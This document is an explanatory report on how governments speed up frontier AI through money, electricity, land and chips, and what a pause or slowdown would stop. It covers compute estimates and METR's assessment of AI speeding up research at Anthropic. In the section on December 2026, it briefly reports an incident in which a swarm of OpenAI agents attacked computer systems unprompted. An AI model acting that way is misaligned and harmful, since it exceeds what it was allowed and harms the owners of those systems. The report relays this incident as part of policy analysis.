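# Government Acceleration of Frontier AI and the Possibility of a Pause

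## What governments want to speed up and what a pause would stop

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, known as developers, train them, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Some governments, especially the American one, want these models to improve faster, and they can help with money, building permits, electricity and rules on who may buy advanced chips. Other people, including some who run the companies governments are trying to help, have asked for a pause or a slowdown since 2023, and much more forcefully since the summer of 2026. They doubt that anyone can yet keep far more capable systems under control.

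Government support goes mostly to the construction of data centres, power supply and chip factories. A pause would stop developers from using the finished computers for certain work, usually training new models.

### How a frontier model is made

A model is a very long list of numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, software feeds the model a great mass of text, code and images, has it predict each next piece, and adjusts the parameters after every error so that the next prediction comes out slightly better. This takes compute, the computing power that chips supply. Engineers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and estimate it with a rule of thumb:

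$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here C is the number of operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters used to process each piece of text, and D is the number of pieces. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion pieces of text would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If 50,000 chips each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, the training would take about ten weeks.

A run of that size needs a large cluster of chips for a long time, which makes pre-training the natural target for a pause. A law can cap the FLOP used in a run or forbid any run larger than the largest so far. Anthropic chose the same stage for its own delay, moving the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). A legal limit could be hard to enforce. Anthropic warned in June that training runs are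 "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

A halt to pre-training also leaves other work running. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that Anthropic's delay does not cover all its research and development. The company's existing models also stay on sale. Later stages of training can continue too. After pre-training, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so staff train it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a person or an automatic check scores the attempts, and the model's parameters are adjusted to favour whatever scored well. Much of the models' skill at long reasoning and independent work comes from this stage. A company that stopped all pre-training could therefore keep improving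 an existing model for a while, though nobody can say with confidence for how long. A pause meant to prevent that has to cover every kind of training.

Testing begins during training and intensifies before release. The developer's staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, check whether the model could help someone commit a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. They also check its alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers intend. The US Commerce Department runs a voluntary review of this kind, and its reviewers have already looked at top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to sources cited in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). Hardly anyone would want to pause testing, but test results can trigger a pause if a rule holds back any failing model until its developer fixes the fault.

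Before the public sees a finished model, the developer's own staff use it, partly to write code and run experiments for the model that will replace it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Taken to its end, this is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human guidance. Limiting internal use would interrupt this process, while delaying a public release would not. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic is introducing a small limit of this kind, a 14-day wait before a new model may help to improve later ones.

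Developers usually release a model through an app or a paid connection to their servers. Some instead publish the model's parameters, so anyone can download and run it. No later order can recall the copies of such an open-weight model, so a pause on its release has to come before the developer publishes the parameters.

Inference is running a finished model, whether for customers or for the developer's own staff. It can use the same chips as training, takes roughly two operations per parameter for each piece of text, and brings in the revenue. Customers notice at once when inference is halted. The US government imposed such a halt in June 2026, when it blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that the government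 had to use export-control law because the country has no safety law specific to AI.

### Pause, slowdown, delayed release and ban

A pause is a temporary halt to a stated activity, and the word means little until someone states which activity. For example, the Future of Life Institute made the idea famous in March 2023 with an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A pause is voluntary when a developer chooses it, alone or with others, and imposed when a law, regulator, court or treaty requires it.

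A slowdown limits the rate of progress, and its supporters in 2026 call it "pacing". Amodei wrote in September that pacing means companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders confirm that they have. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", he wrote.

In practice, a pause and a slowdown can be hard to tell apart. If a developer that starts a new model every 26 weeks waits an extra six weeks before each start, every wait is a pause, and together the waits cut the rate of new models by about a fifth. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's postponed training run is a short voluntary pause in one activity, even though its chief executive called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in the essay that announced the postponement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He was referring to the whole field,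 and he added that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that anyone could build AI safely. In June the company had sounded more open to a pause, saying it wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, from the newsletter Transformer). Anthropic can want that option and still decline to use it, but its emphasis has changed.

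In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (September 2026), former US Treasury official Connor Martin offers a reason why people who fear AI ask only to slow it. He sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if someone can invent something, someone eventually will. On that view, an indefinite pause looks impractical, and the best hope is to slow development enough for safeguards to catch up. This is an argument against an indefinite pause, and a much weaker one against a pause of six months.

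A delayed release keeps a trained model away from customers. This guards against misuse by outsiders and gives the developer time to fix problems. But the developer may still use the model internally, so frontier AI can keep advancing without the public seeing anything new.

A ban lasts until someone repeals it, and it often applies to a kind of system instead of a stage of work. In September, Garekar listed a ban on superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the loose proposals in Congress. News reports also use "ban" for the June order against Anthropic's two models. *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* (Ma, 2026) describes the order as temporary export restrictions, which is a better term for a measure that lasted a couple of weeks.

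### Three degrees of state involvement

The lightest form of support is to remove obstacles. A government can shorten the wait for a building permit or a power line and require less of the companies that train models. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the previous administration's directive on AI oversight. Six months later came America's AI Action Plan, which Garekar summarizes as a blueprint for faster innovation with less federal scrutiny. Under an order that Trump signed in June 2026, companies decide whether the government reviews their new models. Because this kind of support involves no contract, a developer that stops breaks no promise to the state, and the state has no contract terms to invoke if it wants the developer to stop or continue.

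Governments can also pay for part of the work through grants, loans, tax relief, purchases or public supercomputers. One example is the Genesis Mission, the US Energy Department's programme for AI in science. This funding usually comes with conditions, which may or may not provide for a pause. Government shareholdings are harder to classify as funding. Transformer wrote in June 2026 that senior US officials had reportedly discussed taking stakes in major AI companies, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated the idea of ceding some voluntarily. If a company gave its shares away, the government would have paid nothing but would still lose money when a pause lowered the share price.

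In a national project, the government directs or centralises frontier development. Officials decide what to train and when, much as they ran the American atomic bomb programme in the 1940s. A single order could stop the whole project, but it would have to come from the officials who had staked their reputations on it. American policy in December 2026 falls well short of this. Federal officials remove obstacles and fund parts of the work, while developers decide what to train. From Ma's account, even the "AI Force" that Trump promised in September seems to have more to do with law enforcement than with building models.

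### The disagreement in early December 2026

The US administration wants faster development and has rejected a slowdown. "We will not in any way hinder or stifle the Growth" of the industry, Trump wrote in September in a post quoted by Ma, citing the American lead over China. Trump's task force on "super intelligence" has orders that innovation "cannot be bottlenecked", in Curi's paraphrase of its co-chair, Scott Kupor. Its members disagree about how much oversight that allows. To manage the risks, the administration relies largely on the companies themselves, through a voluntary accord on audits and internal controls. Trump and six AI firms signed the accord in September, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Its first deadlines fall on 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external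 auditor*.

Leaders of several developers have called for a slower pace. Amodei did so in September, citing self-improving AI and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. The heads of OpenAI, Google's AI laboratory and xAI agreed within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Altman said OpenAI would welcome slower development, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that about 1,337 employees of Western AI companies have asked the US government to help pace progress. On 30 November Amodei went further and outlined a law with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Some critics think this is still too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's standard of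 safety "woefully inadequate".

### Who pays, and why public decisions still matter

Private companies fund most of frontier AI, using revenue, shareholders' money and debt. AI capital spending on data centres, chips and other equipment could reach 2.5 per cent of US economic output in 2027, according to a projection that the Council on Foreign Relations cites. Martin concludes there that any commercially damaging decision by these companies would probably be felt across the whole American economy.

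Governments nonetheless control several things that a company cannot simply buy. A data centre needs a site, a permit and a connection to the grid, and Ma notes that opposition to these projects became a leading issue in the 2026 midterm elections. The US government also decides which foreign buyers can get the most advanced American chips.

Governments also have a say in whether developers can stop together, because rivals who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination "will require government support", and a week after his essay appeared, subscribers sued several developers over an alleged pact, in a case that Ma describes. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in a post quoted by Garekar that developers who find their own models frightening should slow down and "stop pretending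 you need anyone else's permission". Sacks is right that no law obliges a company to train a model, but a company that stops alone may give rivals that continue time to catch up and take the lead. Anthropic said in June that a credible slowdown would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to check on the others, Quartz reported.

The politics may also be shifting. *Anthropic将下一代AI模型预训练推迟至明年1月* (樊, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, notes that Anthropic postponed its training run as Democrats were regaining control of Congress. A new majority could attach different conditions to public support, or order a halt itself if it could get one past the president.

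Power lines and data centres can take years to plan and build, but a developer can postpone a training run within weeks, and in June 2026 the US government showed that it can block a finished model about as quickly. What happens to a state-backed build-out if the developers stop or are stopped?

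## How spending becomes computing power and more capable models

A budget buys chips, and the number of chips, their speed and the length of a training run determine how much computation the run uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Estimating that figure from a budget is arithmetic with uncertain inputs. Larger runs have usually produced more capable models, but this is an observed pattern, and larger runs account for less of the progress in 2026 than they once did.

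### An Apollo-sized budget

The best-known version of this arithmetic is in Berg and Ho's 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* They imagine the US government pooling private companies' chips and spending as large a share of national output as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme did at its peak. That share was 0.4 per cent for the Manhattan Project, or about $122 billion a year at today's scale, and 0.8 per cent for Apollo, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho assume the government spends the larger sum every year for three years and uses all the chips for one 100-day training run.

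The estimate uses Nvidia's H100 as its benchmark chip, at about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar. (An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the usual precision, which implies a price of about $45,000.) The crudest calculation multiplies $732 billion by that figure and by the 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, giving 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

A footnote to the essay makes four corrections. A fifth of the money goes on things other than hardware, so only 0.8 of it counts. Chips improve by about 30 per cent a year, so the three years of spending are worth 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 years at the first year's prices. Real training runs reach only about 40 per cent of a chip's peak speed. Lastly, engineers can train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which doubles the speed at some cost in precision. The full sum is:

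$$0.8 \times 3.99 \times (2.44 \times 10^{11}) \times (2.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (8.64 \times 10^{6}) \times 0.4 \times 2 \approx 1.18 \times 10^{29}$$

Together the corrections multiply the crude answer by 0.85, so they nearly cancel. Berg and Ho round the result to 1.2 × 10²⁹. That figure would be half as large without the switch to 8-bit numbers. It would fall to about 6.8 × 10²⁸ if the third year's chips, which supply over 40 per cent of the total, arrived too late for the run.

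A training run of 1.18 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be about 5,600 times as large as GPT-4's, which used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and not 10,000 times as large, as Berg and Ho write. Their larger ratio fits their headline result of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which seems to rest on a second method that counts chips instead of dollars. They extend the trend in Nvidia's sales to American companies and arrive at the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. They estimate that a 100-day run on those chips would use around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, although the footnote's own assumptions about speed and precision give about 1.9 × 10²⁹. The essay therefore contains three different estimates, the largest two and a half times the smallest. At their recent rate of growth, training runs would grow by that much in only about seven months.

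Berg and Ho also say the project would run about two years ahead of the trend, and newer data support this. The largest training run with a published estimate used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI figures charted by Our World in Data. It produced OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be about 128 times as large. Training compute for notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and at that pace the industry would reach that size around the start of 2030, two years after the imagined project. However, about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest and best, so the largest run to date may be bigger than the published figure.

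The essay's figure for electricity looks too low. Berg and Ho estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7, and conclude that the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027 could cover it. Their estimate allows about 270 watts for each of the 27 million H100-equivalents, but by their own figures an H100 and its share of the server draw 1,275 watts. Better efficiency in newer chips explains only part of the gap. The rest seems to arise because they scale the power down to 40 per cent to match the chips' average speed, which assumes that a chip waiting for data draws no electricity. Without that step, the project would need about 18.5 gigawatts, twice the planned gas capacity. Epoch AI later estimated that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, which also suggests that the essay's figure is too low. Power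 would therefore probably constrain such a project more than Berg and Ho thought, although several linked sites could share the load.

The calculation has other acknowledged weaknesses. A war over Taiwan might prompt a national project, but it would also cut off much of the chip supply. The calculation also leaves out the price increases that purchases on this scale would cause. Engineers cannot jump straight to a training run hundreds of times larger than the last. They have to work up to it through smaller trial runs, one after another, and extra money does little to speed this up. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more human effort than expected.

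### What public money would add in 2026

When the essay appeared, $244 billion a year sounded extraordinary. By October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for the year, according to figures reported by Fortune: about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Some of that spending is not for AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put worldwide capital spending on AI alone at close to $1 trillion a year, or about 3 per cent of US output, nearly four times Apollo's share. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that spending by five large cloud companies was on course, by the third quarter, to exceed the cash their businesses bring in.

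An Apollo-sized public budget would therefore add about a quarter to what private investors already spend, but it would not increase the number of chips by as much, at least not quickly. Demand for chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for the output of AI models is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. A government that entered this market with $244 billion would mostly take chips from other buyers until factories caught up.

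The supply of AI chips is still growing fast. In October 2026, Josh You reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT's success, it grew roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI. The world's total stock of chips, which includes those sold earlier, grew about 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

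These rates allow a rough check on the national project. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If the stock grows 2.6-fold again during 2026, the United States will end the year with about 37 million H100-equivalents, though some will still be waiting for installation. Berg and Ho hoped a national project would assemble 27 million by the end of 2027. The market seems on course to reach that total a year early, but nobody has used the chips for a training run close to 10²⁹ FLOP.

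AI chips are spread over many owners and uses. On Berg and Ho's assumptions about speed and precision, about 140,000 H100s, less than half a per cent of the American stock, could have trained GPT-6 Astra in 100 days. Much of the rest is used to answer customers' questions, run experiments, choose advertisements or train other companies' models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half.

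A government could therefore concentrate computing power in a way the market has not. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling existing chips would multiply the compute of the largest project by four or five, equal to about a year of the usual growth. Officials would have to deal with only a few owners, since Epoch AI found that five cloud companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in late 2025. But the gain comes only once. The essay also leaves out that chips moved into a giant training run stop serving the customers whose payments finance the next order of chips.

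The market is already consolidating compute without a national project. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If the two companies start with a fifth of the world's compute and increase theirs fourfold a year while the total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five, Epoch AI calculates. After that, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry does, unless the world more than doubles its capital spending every year. A national project that pooled chips in 2027 would bring this consolidation forward and reach the same limit on growth sooner.

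Patience is another thing a state might bring, since it does not need a return within a few years. This is no help in making a single run longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months do not pay, because a developer who waits can start with better methods and better chips. It puts the yearly improvement at about threefold for methods and 1.35-fold for the computing power a dollar buys. Suppose the finishing date is fixed and the developer commits to its methods and hardware at the start. A run of *L* years then does useful work in proportion to

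$$L\,e^{-gL}, \qquad g = \ln(3 \times 1.35) \approx 1.40$$

Useful work is largest when the run length *L* = 1/*g*, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's median estimate. Stretching a run from 100 days to 8.6 months multiplies the raw FLOP by 2.6 but the useful work by only 1.4. A two-year run ending on the same date would do less than half the useful work of an 8.6-month run. This limit applies to governments as much as to companies, though developers can reduce its effect by adding new chips partway through.

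A government's patience would matter more if private investment slumped. Epoch AI sees no guarantee that AI capital spending will keep growing rapidly after 2026, and a government could keep ordering chips after investors stopped. While private money is plentiful, though, a government that buys chips without pooling them or helping to expand supply does little beyond raising prices.

### From a larger run to a more capable model

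Researchers measure the effect of scale most clearly in pre-training. When they increase compute and expand the model and its data in proportion, the model's error in predicting the next piece of text falls along a smooth curve. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by less than the one before. Developers therefore think in multiples, and a budget that grew by a fixed sum each year would buy less and less progress. The curve predicts the average error, but it is a poor guide to when a model will learn a particular skill, such as finding a security flaw or checking a proof.

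Over the last two years, AI capabilities have become less closely tied to the size of the largest known training runs. Before GPT-6 Astra, the largest run known to Epoch AI was that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fourteen months later the known record had not quite doubled, whereas the long-run trend would have multiplied it by more than five. Yet few people would say that AI improved slowly over those months. Undisclosed runs and a change in how developers use their compute may each explain some of the gap. Epoch AI found that on three of four measures, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, while the fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning and on more compute at the time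 of use over the same few months, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

Better methods also let a team do more with the same chips. Algorithms improve threefold each year, so a team can match this year's result next year with a third of the compute. Over the three years of the imagined national project, that compounds to a factor of 27, compared with about 18 from being two years ahead of the trend in compute. Ordinary progress in algorithms would therefore contribute more than the Apollo-sized effort, provided the project had access to the new methods. Better methods also improve the efficiency of running finished models. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the same year in which Epoch AI found that raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

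Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, multiplies the compute of a run by the efficiency of its methods to get "effective compute", a stand-in for capability. Improving efficiency takes researchers with ideas and the compute to test them. Any large project therefore faces a conflict, because putting every available chip into one enormous run takes chips away from the experiments that would have made the next run better.

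### AI that does AI research

Until recently, research labour grew only as fast as developers could hire. The most careful evidence that this has changed comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the fullest public summary of the method, they used about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

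The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's researchers found the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, they judge that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. They are confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. They guess that perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration comes from AI's help with the research, though other causes probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. If that guess is right, the score would have grown only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

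This evidence has limits. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR has two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. The tasks also mostly have clear right answers, and the newest models score near the top of many of the scales. METR did not find AI doing research alone. AI cannot yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic spoke of "signs of life".

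Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the kinds of evidence it had seen, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the report could not have been published without the cuts, and wants Congress to subpoena the full version. That seems reasonable, because the public may be asked to pay for more acceleration,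 and the legislators who must decide whether to speed it up or halt it currently know less about it than a small team of outside evaluators.

In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. METR also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

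How much faster must the researchers be working for overall progress to double? Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates this in three steps. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so better methods have to supply all of the extra speed. If methods accounted for a share *a* of past progress, and total progress is now *s* times as fast, then methods must be improving at

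$$1 + \frac{s-1}{a}$$

times their old rate. With *s* = 2, and *a* between a half and two thirds, that is 2.5 to 3 times, which Cotra widens to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty. Next, Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally, so that the rate of discovery goes up with the square root of labour. Researchers would then need to get through four to nine times as much work. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when everyone works faster, which brings the figure to about ten. Staff at Anthropic informally report a twelvefold gain.

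The agreement between the estimates of ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ten is worked backwards from METR's doubling and the squaring magnifies any error. With METR's alternative figure of 1.4 and *a* at one half, methods need to improve only 1.8 times as fast and researchers to do about 3.2 times as much, compared with nine times as much for a full doubling. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts instead from Anthropic's report that its engineers added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, if the quality of the code has not fallen. Others at METR disagree, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The estimates all point to a large increase but differ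 on its size.

This matters for public spending because AI models running on chips can now do some of the work of staff. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's researchers are doubling their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices an outside customer would pay. A developer with spare chips and a strong internal model can assign thousands of copies of it to research. More compute then leads to better training methods as well as larger training runs, so a subsidy for chips could speed up progress by more than Berg and Ho's multiplication suggests.

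### What a government can and cannot buy

Chips are the easiest input for a government to buy, though its purchases may partly displace other customers. It can also buy electricity, buildings, time on existing machines, and compute for experiments, which companies may neglect if they are short of capacity to serve customers. It can offer high salaries too, but few people have trained a frontier model, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much however many people it hired.

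Developers guard their methods closely, as Anthropic's redactions show, so a well-funded newcomer would have to rediscover them or hire people who know them. At threefold yearly progress, a team whose methods are one year behind needs three times as many chips to match the leader, and a team two years behind needs nine times as many. If methods are now improving three times as fast as before, the upper end of Cotra's range, a team one year behind would need 27 times as many. An Apollo budget of $244 billion could not make up for that, because it is only about six times what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year.

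A developer's best internal models are just as hard to buy. A public laboratory can pay for access to released models, but these may lag behind the ones the company already uses for its own research. A government could avoid this problem by taking over a developer or ordering several to pool their methods, as a full national project might. Otherwise, public money accelerates frontier AI most when it goes to the few companies that already have the methods and internal models. Several of those companies are now asking for a slower pace.

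## What governments do to speed construction: money, electricity, land and chips

A developer with the right methods and plenty of money still needs a building with enough electricity to run its chips. The building is the quickest part. In 2024 xAI took 122 days to turn an old appliance factory in Memphis into its first data centre, and a company that starts on bare ground usually needs about two years. Power lines, power stations and chip factories take much longer, so governments can save or waste the most time on those.

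In 2024 Epoch AI examined four things that might stop training runs from growing about fourfold a year until 2030: electricity, chip production, training data and the delays inside very large clusters. It concluded that electricity would probably run short first and chips second. The 2026 market does not show whether this forecast was right. Rents for AI chips have risen, but a shortage of either electricity or chips could have raised them, because a chip earns rent only once it has power.

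### Electricity

A new data centre must queue for a grid connection while the utility checks whether local lines and power stations can carry the extra load at the year's peak demand. If they cannot, more capacity must be built before the site opens. In Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre hub in the United States, the utility Dominion warned in 2024 that the biggest new sites might wait up to seven years. New power stations also queue for connections. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that those completed in 2023 typically took nearly five years to go from requesting a connection to operating, compared with less than two in 2008.

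Many developers try to avoid the queue by generating power on site, usually from gas. Three manufacturers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, make most of the world's large gas turbines, and by 2025 some customers faced waits of up to seven years. A government can do little about this in the short run. It could order a manufacturer to serve data centres first, but other power stations would then wait longer for their turbines. Small turbines arrive sooner but burn more fuel for the same electricity. According to environmental lawyers, xAI ran as many as 35 of them in Memphis before it held an air-pollution permit. The county health department approved 15 in July 2025.

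Nuclear plants take even longer to build. Builders poured the first concrete for the newest American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, in 2013, and they began commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new licences within 18 months, which shortens licensing but not construction. Reopening a closed reactor is quicker. Constellation Energy announced in September 2024 that it would restart a unit at Three Mile Island to supply Microsoft, and it later set a target of 2027.

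Price is not the main obstacle to supplying electricity for AI training. Epoch AI expected the equipment to power a training run in 2030 to cost only about 40 per cent as much as the chips, and thought that a buyer willing to pay for new gas or solar plants could have them within three to five years of deciding to build. Companies spend part of that time waiting for permission, and governments can shorten that wait.

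On 23 July 2025, the day the White House published the AI Action Plan, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres that cost at least $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts, roughly a tenth of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Agencies are supposed to exempt more of these projects from full environmental review, which often takes two years or more. The Interior Department had already cut its longest reviews of energy projects on federal land to about 28 days, citing the energy emergency that Trump declared in January 2025. The faster procedure excludes wind and solar farms, even though they are among the quickest power plants to build.

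These savings don't help the many data centres that never needed a federal review. A company that builds on private land with private money mostly needs permission from a county and a connection from a utility, and the president controls neither. Building on federal land avoids the need for county permission. In July 2025 the Energy Department picked four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for data centres and power plants. The sites have roads, guards and a long history of nuclear work, but developers still have to find electricity.

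The US government's fastest emergency power over electricity supply is to order existing plants to keep running. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary issue such orders for up to 90 days at a time. They take effect at once but add no new capacity. In May 2025, about a week before the owner of the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan planned to close it, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered it to stay open, and he later renewed the order. The owner put the cost of the first five weeks at $29 million.

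Changing the terms on which data centres connect to the grid could do more. Most grids have power to spare except in a few very hot or very cold hours. A data centre that agrees to cut its demand in those hours, or to run on its own generators, can often connect before grid upgrades are finished. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users accepted cuts of 0.25% of their yearly consumption. Epoch AI estimates that all US data centres drew a little over 20 gigawatts on average in 2024. The Duke estimate leaves out bottlenecks in local lines, so the real figure is lower. In October 2025 Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power lines, to write national rules for connecting users above 20 megawatts, with faster treatment for those that accept cuts in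 demand.

Regulators can also lengthen the wait for electricity. Amazon had contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania campus, but Epoch AI recounts that two utilities objected that the arrangement would let Amazon avoid its fair share of grid costs. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission blocked the arrangement's expansion in November 2024. Amazon later signed a larger deal that sends the power through the public grid.

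### Chips and where they may go

A fabrication plant, or fab, prints circuits onto silicon wafers. In a step called advanced packaging, a second plant then mounts each processor beside stacks of fast memory, which are made in other factories. In 2024, Epoch AI identified packaging and memory as the tightest constraints in this supply chain. A new fab therefore adds few AI chips unless packaging capacity and memory production also grow.

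TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the leading AI chips, is building its largest foreign site in Phoenix, Arizona. It chose the site in 2020 and promised $12 billion. The first fab took about three and a half years from groundbreaking to volume production at the end of 2024. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that this fab was contributing to profits by July 2026. Chen expected equipment to reach the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and the third in September 2027. *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the second fab should start making more advanced 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027, earlier than TSMC's original date of 2028.

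TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, with Trump present. It will eventually make and package chips as advanced as A14, the generation after 2-nanometre, on the 2,000-acre site, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). In 2025, wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips still had to be sent from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC gave no production date, but the new fab would open in mid-2030 if it took as long as the first.

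The size of TSMC's investment in Arizona is disputed. *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion* (Cirrone, 2026) gives the company's figure of $265 billion, while *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a White House release that gives $365 billion. According to Faisal, the gap arose at the ceremony, when TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, spoke of investing another $100 billion and Trump added it to the total. TSMC then told Reuters that this was the same $100 billion Wei had mentioned in July, but the White House kept the higher figure.

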